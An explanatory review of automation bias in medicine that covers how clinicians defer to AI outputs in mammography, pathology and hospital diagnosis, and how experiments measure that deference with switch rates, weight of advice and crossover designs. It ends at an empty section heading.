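# Automation bias in clinical decision-making: how clinicians defer to AI and how it is measured

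## What is automation bias in clinical work?

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated output when other available evidence should lead to a different decision. Psychologists first described it in pilots. Researchers have since looked for it in medicine, where radiologists, pathologists, intensive care doctors and general physicians work with artificial intelligence (AI) that marks suspicious spots on an image, estimates a risk or proposes a diagnosis. The clinician remains responsible for the decision, but often makes it while looking at the AI's output.

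In a simple case, a radiologist reads a screening mammogram, a set of breast X-rays from a woman without symptoms. An AI has analysed the same images and places a prompt (a mark or score) on any region it rates as suspicious, but it has placed none here. The radiologist calls the mammogram normal, although a cancer is visible and the radiologist might well have found it without the AI.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested how ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme respond when AI misses a cancer. The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The AI had missed cancers in 14 of the cases. On those, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of diseased cases that a reader calls diseased) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI, or from about ten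 of the 14 cancers to five or six. Because the researchers deliberately loaded the test set with AI errors, the drop gives some evidence of how readers respond to a missing prompt, but it doesn't measure how often AI misses cancers in a screening clinic.

In this example the AI made a false-negative suggestion, meaning it gave no warning although disease was present. A reader who misses the cancer because the AI did not flag it makes an omission error. A false-positive suggestion flags disease that is not there. A clinician who acts on wrong AI advice, for instance by recalling a healthy woman for further tests, makes a commission error. Commission errors of this sort lower specificity, the share of healthy cases that a reader calls healthy. In this experiment, however, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% to 39% on the 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly flagged, so they were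 evidently able to disregard a prompt.

Deference, the wider term, means moving one's judgement toward the AI's output, whether that output is right or wrong. A radiologist who looks again because of an AI prompt and finds a tumour has deferred, to the patient's benefit. Under-reliance means giving correct AI advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial that may contain an example. Physicians who worked through written cases with the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why physicians benefited so little from the model, but its investigators proposed several explanations, including that physicians dismissed its correct suggestions.

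A single missed cancer cannot establish automation bias, because the reader might have missed it without AI. In the mammography experiment, readers without AI missed roughly three in ten of those 14 cancers. The evidence for automation bias is a difference in rates, either between readings with and without AI or between cases with right and wrong advice. Researchers use several formulas to express this difference.

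### From the cockpit to the mammogram

The concept took shape in aviation research in the 1990s. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with electronic displays fly scenarios in which they could make omission and commission errors. They traced such errors to people's habit of treating the computer's cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes an example from simulated flights between Los Angeles and San Francisco, in which the cockpit's alert system falsely reported an engine fire. Although the pilots had been reminded during their preparation that five other indicators of engine fire were available, virtually all of them shut down an engine. As an alternative to blind faith in the machine, the magazine suggested that a pilot who has not been following events closely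 may doubt himself before he doubts the computer.

Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a computer task that required them to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could err and that the other instruments never did. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted. Students followed it 3.92 times on average, and nearly a quarter of them followed it all six times.

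The aid still improved the students' overall performance, from 83.68 correct responses to 88.67, because its advice was good on the other 88 events. The students guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so people can apparently rely heavily on a system even while underestimating it.

The same problem appeared in medicine with computer-aided detection (CAD), software that prompts a film reader to look at possibly abnormal areas of a mammogram and leaves the interpretation to the reader. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied a product that had prompted around 90% of cancers in earlier evaluations, with about two prompts per case. They assembled 60 cases that included 30 cancers, 20 of which CAD had missed by marking either nothing or only the wrong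 places. Twenty readers judged the cases with the CAD output and recalled 52% of the cancers.

That figure was so low that the team suspected the cancers might be too hard to see, and they recruited 19 other readers to judge the same films without CAD. These readers had significantly higher sensitivity, and the gap was widest for the cancers that CAD had failed to prompt. Because the second group was added later, readers were not randomly assigned to read with or without CAD, which weakens the comparison. A later analysis, *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013), pointed out that the same tool can help some readers and hinder others.

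Studies of software that does not search images found similar results. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which correct computer alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect ones increased them by 86.6%. Participants missed dangerous orders when no alert appeared and acted on false alerts. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. Some patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

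Present-day AI has changed the problem, partly by being more useful. In MASAI, a Swedish screening trial with more than 105,000 participants, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, according to Sánchez. As the advice improves, clinicians lose more by ignoring it, and it becomes more natural for them to stop checking it.

### Complacency, anchoring and reasonable trust

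Writers on clinical AI often use "automation bias" loosely for any error that involves a computer. Automation bias differs from three related ideas, although they can be hard to tell apart in a given case.

Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that is usually right. It concerns how closely a person watches the system over an hour or a shift, whereas automation bias concerns what the person decides about a case. Challen and colleagues (2019) write in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has been generally reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) also lists complacency and automation bias separately, and links complacency to highly reliable systems.

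The two can meet in one mistake. A radiologist who has begun to skim unmarked images, after a long run of correct ones, and so misses a cancer has been complacent and has also made an omission error. Commission errors are easier to sort. Skitka distinguished people who never look for other information before following the computer from people who look, see the contradiction and discount it. Complacency may explain why someone does not look. It does not explain why someone sees the contrary evidence and sides with the machine. (A mark on an image may also draw the eyes away from everything unmarked, which is a matter of attention more than of trust.)

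Anchoring is a pull toward the first value seen, whatever its source. A colleague's guess or the diagnosis on a referral letter can cause it, as can a computer's output. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their diagnostic accuracy suffered to a similar extent either way, which suggests that some of what is called automation bias is a general tendency to defer to advice. Anchoring can also lead to under-reliance on AI, because a physician who has already settled on a diagnosis may stay too close to it when the AI makes a correct suggestion.

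Reasonable trust is the hardest thing to tell from automation bias, because following a tool that is usually right can be the correct policy even when it sometimes misleads. Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 80 of 100 cases correctly, a tool diagnoses 90 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If she always follows the tool, she will get 18 cases right that she would have got wrong alone and 8 wrong that she would have got right, a net gain of 10 correct diagnoses. A study of only the 8 cases where the tool misled her would make her policy seem reckless.

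Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department where the guideline directs her to use an AI system for patients with chest pain. She believes the system diagnoses more accurately than the average cardiology specialist. For one patient, it gives a 76% likelihood of condition A, 13% of condition B and 11% of a range of less likely conditions. Condition A broadly fits the patient's history and symptoms, so she treats for A, but the patient has one of the unlikely conditions, for which that treatment is very risky. Holm and colleagues argue that over-reliance in such circumstances is predictable and in most cases not negligent. On a strict definition it may not be automation bias either, since none of the information she had pointed clearly away from A. It would be automation bias if the electrocardiogram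 had shown plain signs of the other condition and she had passed over them because of the 76% figure.

Automation bias is harder to identify in clinical work than in Skitka's laboratory task. Her students had instruments that were never wrong, so following the aid when the instruments contradicted it was plainly a mistake. Mammograms and histories of chest pain are ambiguous, so it takes clinical judgement to say whether they should have changed the decision. Comparing aided decisions with those clinicians make unaided avoids some of this difficulty.

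Sánchez calls the behaviour that avoids both failures "calibrated reliance". The clinician thinks of possible diagnoses before looking at the AI's answer, weighs that answer alongside the other evidence and looks into any conflict between the two. He presents this as one end of a continuum and does not claim to have observed clinicians who fit it. A 2026 review, *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, places clinicians on a similar scale, from aversion to algorithms to automation bias, and adds that a radiologist may move along it as the tool becomes familiar.

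### How AI output reaches the clinician

A clinician's ability to check AI advice depends a good deal on when and in what form it arrives. When the output is on the screen from the start, the reader never forms a view without it. In mammography, the output is typically a set of outlined regions with scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the experiment with ten NHS readers, reproduces a normal mammogram on which the AI had outlined three regions, two with a suspicion score of 35% and one with 10%. Six of the ten readers had marked a suspicious area on it when they read unaided, but only two did with the AI's outlines visible. One possible explanation is that the low scores reassured readers more than the outlines worried them.

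Other systems show their output after an unaided read. Researchers in the British CAD studies told readers to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the computer's prompts, but this relies on readers following the instruction. Some screening programmes build the order into the workflow. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes one in which two human readers decided first, and a case went to an arbitrator if both had decided against recalling the woman but the AI flagged her images. This found an additional 0.7 to 1.6 cancers per 1,000 women. A missing prompt cannot mislead the two readers because they decide before any output appears, although knowing that an AI check follows could conceivably make them less careful.

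Some systems show their output only when the reader asks for it. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* describes a workstation where the reader probes a spot on a mammogram to see the computer's malignancy rating for it, if there is one. The rest of the image has no marks, so the reader can't infer anything from their absence. However, the workstation also doesn't help the reader find a cancer in a place they don't probe.

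AI can also move scans with urgent findings to the top of the radiologist's worklist. The radiology review describes a hospital deployment where this cut the mean time to a report from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes for scans that showed a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. A scan's position in the list is then a form of advice. A trainee who opens a case that the AI has moved to the top can no longer take an uninfluenced first look, and a scan left far down the list may seem reassuring before anyone has opened it.

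Language models give their advice in writing, as a draft report, a list of possible diagnoses or a treatment plan. A radiologist can easily inspect a marked region, but Sánchez argues that checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. He also thinks it plausible that fluent, assured prose conveys more confidence than the output deserves, but found no study that tested this directly. *Black Box Warning* anticipates commission errors with serious consequences, such as starting antiretroviral drugs too early in a patient with HIV and a cryptococcal (fungal) infection. The advice also depends on what the physician types, so two doctors with the same patient may receive different suggestions, and the model cannot account for a finding that the doctor has overlooked.

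## How do experiments measure deference to AI?

To measure deference, researchers need to know what a clinician would have decided without the AI, or with different advice from it. They can ask clinicians for a judgement before and after seeing the advice. They can have the same clinicians read the same cases with and without AI, some weeks apart. Or they can randomly assign clinicians to receive either correct or flawed advice.

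Counting how often clinicians accept the AI's recommendations isn't enough to measure deference, because a clinician who accepts one may have been about to make the same decision anyway. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) summarises a review of 45 studies whose outcomes included acceptance of advice, attitudes to AI and performance.

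### Judgement before and after advice

Psychologists call the simplest design a judge-advisor system. A participant (the judge) makes an estimate, sees an advisor's estimate and then makes a final one. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, used this design with 157 general practitioners (GPs) in Britain. Each GP read 20 vignettes, short descriptions of hypothetical patients with symptoms that could suggest bowel cancer. The GP estimated how many of 100 such patients would have the cancer, gave a range around that number and rated how likely they were to refer the patient urgently. The GP then saw the same vignette with an estimate from QCancer, a real risk calculator, and could revise all three answers. GPs who wanted to keep their first answers had to type them in again, so that they wouldn't keep them just to save effort.

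For each case, this design compares the same person's judgments before and after seeing the AI's advice, made minutes apart with the same case information. It can therefore show how people respond to correct and incorrect advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback (9.6 points among students).

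However, the clinician has already settled on an answer when the advice arrives, so the design can't show what happens when AI prompts are on the screen from the start. It is also poorly suited to studying omission errors, because the reader has searched the whole image before learning that the AI marked nothing. Recording a first answer may also make people reluctant to change it. On the other hand, showing the case again and asking for any revisions encourages people to make them, and a second look can change a judgement even without advice. A control group that gets the second look but no advice would show how often this happens.

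### The same cases, weeks apart

Other researchers have clinicians read a set of cases twice, once with AI and once without, and leave a gap (a "washout" period) for memories to fade. *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software* used this design with prostate MRI scans. Each of 16 readers received 30 cases, split into two groups of 15. In the first session they read group A with AI and group B without it. Four weeks later they did the reverse, which makes the design a "counterbalanced crossover". Anything they remembered or learned should have helped both conditions about equally, because each condition came first for half the cases.

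Since the AI's output can be present throughout a reading, this design can show when readers miss cancers because no prompt appeared. The experiment with ten NHS breast screening readers used two sessions for this purpose, but the readers always worked unaided first.

Clinicians who read the same cases twice may remember them from the first reading. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, reviewed 110 experiments from two radiology journals and judged 68 of them open to memory bias. The median gap between readings was 14 days, whereas earlier research had found that 50 days was enough to eliminate conscious memory of the images. Fifteen of the 68 experiments showed at least one condition in the same order to every reader. *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* found gaps ranging from a few hours to two months, and warns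 that a reader's diagnostic criteria may change during a long gap.

Readers are also inconsistent even without AI. A radiologist who sees the same ambiguous mammogram twice will sometimes give two different answers. Averaging over many cases evens out these differences, but researchers can't tell whether the AI changed the reader's mind in any one case. They would need another unaided reading to measure how often readers contradict themselves.

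Some studies mix the two designs. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists read each chest X-ray alone and then with detection software, and repeated this a month later with a different version of the software. The researchers compared aided and unaided readings only within a session. This avoids the drift between sessions, but radiologists may change a reading because they looked at the X-ray a second time, not because of the software.

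### Correct or flawed advice, assigned at random

The third approach compares different people. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from the language model GPT-4o. Half of the physicians were offered the model's unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the vignettes. Three physicians who did not know the group assignments graded the reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

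Random assignment gives a strong reason to think that the flawed advice caused the difference. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't separate the harm done by flawed advice from the loss of the help that correct advice would have given. If physicians working alone would have scored 79%, correct advice added about six points and flawed advice took away about six. If they would have scored 73%, the flawed advice did no harm on balance. The trial also can't show which physicians changed their minds, because none of them saw a case twice or had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. A physician who gave the wrong diagnosis might have reached it unaided.

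The advice was also optional, and about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering flawed advice, which is probably smaller than the effect of reading it. Averaging over all six vignettes further lowers the measured effect. If all the harm occurred on the three vignettes with errors, the 14-point difference would be an average of 28 points on those three.

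Researchers can also randomly assign whether clinicians see an explanation with an AI prediction. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) describes an experiment that did this with hospital clinicians.

### Switch rates and the weight of advice

When the judgement is a choice between categories, such as cancer or no cancer, researchers can count how often clinicians switch their answer after seeing AI advice. A switch from a correct answer to a wrong one is negative, and a switch from a wrong answer to a correct one is positive. These are sometimes called negative and positive consultations. The switch rates depend heavily on which cases researchers include in the denominator.

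Suppose a clinician judges 100 cases and the AI is wrong on 20 of them. Her first judgement was right on 14 of those 20, but she changes it to a wrong one on 6 of the 14 after seeing the AI's advice. The negative switch rate is 6%, because it counts these changes as a share of all 100 cases. As a share of the 14 cases where the AI could have misled her, the rate is 43%.

Both figures are correct. The 6% measures how often the problem arises with this tool and these cases, while the 43% measures how readily the clinician gives up a correct answer. If a better tool were wrong on only 10 cases and she behaved the same way, she might be right at first on 7 of them and give up her correct answer on 3. The rate over all cases would halve to 3%, but the second rate would still be 43%.

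Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) tested AI agents in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* and used the narrower denominator, counting only cases that an agent had first answered correctly. They also found that including cases in which an agent never read the advice can distort the rate. One model did not request the false finding in 7 of 15 cases, and its error rate rose from 20% to 37.5% when they excluded those cases.

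The positive switch rate also depends on which cases are counted. In the invented example, suppose the clinician was wrong at first on 20 of the 80 cases where the AI was right, and switched to the correct answer on 12 of them. Her positive switch rate is 12% of all cases, or 60% of the cases where she was wrong and the AI was right. Her accuracy rises from 74% to 80%, but she also gave up six correct answers, which would not be visible in a study that reported only overall accuracy.

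For numerical judgements, such as a percentage risk, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a doctor first estimates a 30% risk, the AI says 50% and the doctor's final estimate is 40%, the weight she gave the AI's advice is (40 − 30) ÷ (50 − 30), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely. A negative weight means she moved away from it. The formula doesn't include the true risk, so the weight is 0.5 whether the AI was right or badly wrong. Whether 0.5 is too much depends on how accurate the doctor and the AI each are.

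The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the AI's, because the denominator is then zero. Pálfi and colleagues excluded 215 of their 3,140 responses for this reason, so the measure can't cover cases where the AI exactly confirmed the GP's view. Small gaps between the first estimate and the AI's can also produce extreme values. A GP who moves from 48 to 53 when the AI says 50 has a weight of 2.5. By convention, researchers replace values above 1 with 1 and negative values with 0, as Pálfi and colleagues did for 106 responses.

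The GPs rarely moved about halfway to the algorithm's estimate, even though their average weight was 0.54. Only 12% of responses had a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. In 29% of responses they kept their original estimate, and in 27% they adopted the algorithm's.

Switches and weights can also lead to different conclusions about the same decision. If a treatment depends on whether a doctor's estimate exceeds 25%, a change from 26% to 24% counts as a switch, but a change from 40% to 90% does not.

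### A study of tumour-cell estimates

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used both kinds of measure with 28 pathology experts (25 pathologists, two residents and one non-physician staff member), more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. Counting the cells takes too long for routine work, so pathologists estimate by eye, and their estimates vary widely.

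The participants first judged 20 images online without help. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images while seeing an AI's estimate, the cells it had detected, and example images meant to explain its reasoning. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working detector that the team had trained on one of the study's three image collections. Its estimates were highly accurate for about half the images and substantially too high or too low for the rest, and the team did not plant any of these errors.

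The experts' estimates were closer to the reference values in the round with AI. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it.

Rosbach and colleagues called an estimate correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the reference value, since direct DNA sequencing requires at least that share of tumour cells. The 28 experts made 560 estimates with AI, and in 67 of them the expert crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI. Twenty-nine of these switches were positive (from wrong to correct) and 38 were negative (from correct to wrong). The team divided the 38 negative switches by the 560 estimates to get an automation bias rate of about 7%.

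That denominator includes every estimate for which the AI was right or the expert was initially wrong. A negative switch was impossible in those cases, so the experts must have given up correct answers more than 7% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted them. The team points out that a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields. Similar rates don't necessarily mean similar deference, because the rate also depends on how often each tool errs.

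The average error fell even though negative switches outnumbered positive ones. This can happen because an estimate can improve a good deal without crossing the cutoff that counts as a switch, for instance by moving from 70% to 55% when the true figure is 50%.

The team also fitted linear mixed-effects models, a form of regression that allows for repeated answers from the same person. The main model predicted each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate, with a separate baseline for each expert. The coefficient was 0.55 for the expert's first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. For a given first estimate, the final estimate therefore tended to be 4.4 points higher when the AI's estimate was 10 points higher. When the AI's estimate was further from the truth than the expert's first estimate, the AI's coefficient was 0.30, so the experts apparently gave poor advice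 less weight but did not ignore it.

Rosbach and colleagues interpret the positive coefficient as anchoring on the AI, but anchoring probably explains only part of it. The experts made a fresh estimate for each image after two weeks, and a fresh estimate will tend toward the true percentage, as the AI's does. The two estimates would therefore be somewhat correlated even if the experts had never seen the AI's number. Similarly, some of the 38 negative switches may have been ordinary inconsistency near the 25% line. Another unaided round would have shown how much of the movement to attribute to the AI.

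Time pressure did not make negative switches more frequent, with 19 in 280 estimates both with and without a countdown. But their average error was larger with the countdown, at 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. The team attributes this to people in a hurry relying more on the AI and so following it further when it is wrong. In the mixed-effects models, the AI's coefficient was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it.

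The finding about severity is tentative. It rests on 19 switches in each condition, and the errors varied so much within each group that an eight-point difference could easily be due to chance. The numbers are also too small to rule out a moderate difference in frequency.

The evidence that experts relied more on the AI when hurried is statistically stronger. The team scored reliance with a variant of the weight of advice, which divides the size of the change by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the AI's estimate. The average score rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, a statistically significant difference. But the variant doesn't distinguish moves toward the AI's estimate from moves away from it. If an expert moves from 30% to 20% when the AI says 50%, the ordinary weight is −0.5, while the variant gives 0.25. If experts estimate less consistently when they have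 ten seconds, that alone could raise the score. A countdown on each image is also unlike the pressure in a pathology department, which comes from the number of specimens waiting.

In a further model, reliance scores fell by 0.06 for each step up a four-step scale of experience, and by 0.03 for each point of confidence (on a five-point scale) in the unaided estimate. They rose by 0.08 for each point of confidence in the aided estimate. Experts may have felt more confident when their answer ended up close to the AI's, so this last result doesn't show that confidence causes reliance.

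### What can distort the results

Most AI tools make too few errors for a convenient experiment. If an AI is wrong in 5% of cases, a clinician must judge 400 cases to see 20 errors. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, describes a similar difficulty with rare diseases in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), where a trial in actual clinical conditions may require too many patients. Many researchers therefore run planted-error experiments, in which they deliberately make some of the AI's suggestions wrong. In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, the AI's suggestion was wrong in 12 of the 40 main cases. In the Pakistani trial, the group given flawed advice saw wrong suggestions in half of the vignettes.

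The overall loss of accuracy in a study with frequent planted errors doesn't predict the loss in a clinic where the AI is usually right. A switch rate that counts only the cases where harm was possible is a better guide, but applying it to the clinic assumes that clinicians treat a reliable tool the same way as an unreliable one. They may well follow the reliable tool more readily, in which case the study would underestimate how often they would accept a given error. This depends on whether participants notice the planted errors, which is harder if nobody tells them the right answers.

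Some experiments use a simulated AI. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment believed that the suggestions they saw came from a real AI product that was new. Simulation lets researchers control the number and type of errors. It also lets them build up trust first, and in Dratsch's experiment the first ten suggestions were always correct. But invented mistakes may be easier or harder to recognise than real ones. A real detector might fail mainly on blurred or unusual images that people also find difficult, whereas a researcher can attach a wrong label to an easy case. The tumour-cell study avoided this problem by using a working AI, but this left few negative switches to analyse.

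When participants always use the AI in the second round, what they learned in the first can affect the results. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* had 42 physicians diagnose the same 40 cases before and after help from a language model, on the same day and without a crossover, so any improvement may be partly due to having a second try. This practice effect exaggerates the benefit of AI and hides some of its harm. It could explain part of the pathologists' improvement, but it is unlikely to explain the NHS readers' results, since they missed more of the cancers on the second reading.

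Few experiments compare how clinicians respond to the same advice from an AI and from a person. Bruun, White and colleagues (2022), in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, did so with 283 palliative care professionals. Participants read five patient summaries, estimated each patient's chance of surviving two weeks, saw another estimate as advice, and then gave a final estimate. The advice always came from the same prognostic algorithm, but the researchers told half the participants that it came from another clinician. The average weight of advice was 0.44 when participants believed the advice came from an algorithm and 0.31 when they believed it came from a colleague.

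The labels weren't quite equal, because Bruun and colleagues also told the algorithm group that the tool had proved as accurate as a doctor or nurse. They didn't plant errors either, so their result concerns how much weight clinicians give to advice in general. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, summarised by Roy and colleagues, wrong advice lowered clinicians' accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Without a human advisor for comparison, a planted-error experiment that finds wrong advice leads clinicians astray can't show that they would have resisted the same advice from a colleague.

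## How far does wrong AI advice change clinicians' decisions?

In experiments that plant errors in an AI's advice, clinicians make more mistakes when the advice is wrong. The reported loss of accuracy ranges from about 11 to about 60 percentage points, largely because studies use different baselines. Some compare wrong advice with no advice, which measures the harm the wrong advice does. Others compare it with correct advice, which usually gives a larger number because it also includes the benefit of correct advice.

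### Wrong categories on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reported the 60-point gap. The researchers had 27 radiologists assign each of 50 mammograms a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from normal to highly suggestive of cancer. The category helps determine whether a woman returns to routine screening or has further tests, but it isn't a diagnosis.

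A supposed AI product suggested a category for each mammogram. Screenshots published with the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) show a convincing interface that loads an image, appears to evaluate it and displays a heat map the reader can turn off. The suggested category was right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

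| Experience | Radiologists | Correct category when the AI was right | Correct category when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right. Choosing the correct category in those cases meant accepting the suggestion, so these figures are also the rates at which the radiologists accepted right suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose a wrong category 80% of the time. They therefore accepted at most 80% of wrong suggestions, which is about the rate at which they accepted right ones. The true rate is probably somewhat lower, since some of them will have chosen a third category. The very experienced radiologists accepted 82% of right suggestions and at most 55% of wrong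 ones, so they could often tell the two apart.

The groups also differed when the AI suggested too high a category, an error that can lead to unnecessary tests. On the team's measure of bias, inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0, moderately experienced ones 2.4 and very experienced ones 1.2. The lead researcher, Thomas Dratsch, had expected the less experienced readers to follow wrong suggestions, but told RSNA he was surprised that highly experienced radiologists did so too. The most experienced group had only five radiologists, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

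The experiment had no unaided readings, so the 60 points don't measure the harm alone. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study of brain scans, did include them. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in artery walls) in 20 cases, once with AI and once without. In some cases the AI flagged a harmless variation in the arteries. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced ones.

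This suggests that wrong AI advice substantially worsens junior readers' performance compared with their own unaided work. The evidence about senior readers is weaker, because 30 readings are too few to reliably detect a moderate effect. Also, a reader who rates a scan as slightly suspicious has not diagnosed an aneurysm and might rule one out on further examination.

Experience may offer less protection when the AI fails to flag something, because there is no false prompt for the expert to inspect and dismiss. The NHS readers were experienced, yet with the AI they found far fewer of the cancers it had missed than they had found unaided.

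### Biased predictions in respiratory failure

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) measured hospital clinicians' accuracy with and without AI. Doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states each received written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden failure of the lungs to supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. The cases included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

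Everyone began with two cases without AI. In the next six, an AI model scored the likelihood of each of the three conditions from 0 to 100. Three of these cases used a reasonably accurate model, and the other three used a deliberately biased model.

The biases imitated shortcuts that a model might learn from flawed data. The trial's registry record, *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis* (trials.co), describes three biased versions of the model. One always gave a high likelihood of heart failure if the patient had a body mass index of 30 or more. Another always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older, and the third always gave a high likelihood of COPD if the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Each clinician saw only one of the biases, and the model's scores for the other two conditions were standard.

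Clinicians made 73.0% of the judgements correctly without AI. Accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points with the standard model and fell by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5), to 61.7%, with the biased one.

That average may hide a larger effect, because the model was biased on only one of the three judgements in each case. If the entire loss fell on that judgement, clinicians' accuracy on it dropped by about 34 points. According to The Hospitalist, the loss was mainly in specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients did not have, as one would expect when the model's bias always made a condition look more likely.

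The unaided cases always came first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison with them. But clinicians saw both standard and biased predictions within the same block of six cases, and they were 14 points less accurate with the biased ones, so tiredness is unlikely to explain most of the loss of accuracy.

Reports of the trial differ on its size. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives 572 participants, which may include people who entered the survey but did not get far enough to count. The published results cover 457 clinicians who were randomised and completed at least one case, and the registry also lists 457. Some of them may not have finished all nine cases, and anyone who stopped early contributed less to the averages.

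#### Why the heat maps did not help

The researchers also tested whether showing clinicians what the AI based its prediction on would prevent this kind of error, as is commonly proposed. They randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see predictions alone. The explanation was a heat map over the chest X-ray, highlighting the regions that most affected the model's score. It appeared whenever the score for a condition was above 50.

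The biased models highlighted regions unrelated to the disease. Michael Sjoding, one of the researchers, explained in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) that the model that associated heart failure with obesity highlighted body fat. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith mention low bone density as the irrelevant feature in patients over 80. The researchers expected clinicians to notice that the highlighted regions were irrelevant and disregard the model's score.

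Accuracy with the biased models still fell by 9.1 points when clinicians saw the heat maps, compared with 11.3 points when they didn't. The difference of 2.3 points (after rounding) was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The explanations may therefore have done nothing or even slight harm, or they may have prevented more than half of the loss, but the trial rules out their having prevented all of it.

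The heat maps may have failed because they show which parts of an image influenced the model but not why. A doctor who sees a bright patch over soft tissue has to work out that the model is using the patient's weight as a sign of heart failure. Sarah Jabbour, the lead researcher, made a similar point to Malcom and Smith, saying that clinicians must understand what an explanation is communicating. Many participants were also poorly prepared to suspect this kind of error, since two-thirds of them did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographic characteristics, according to AuntMinnieEurope.

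### Planted errors from a language model

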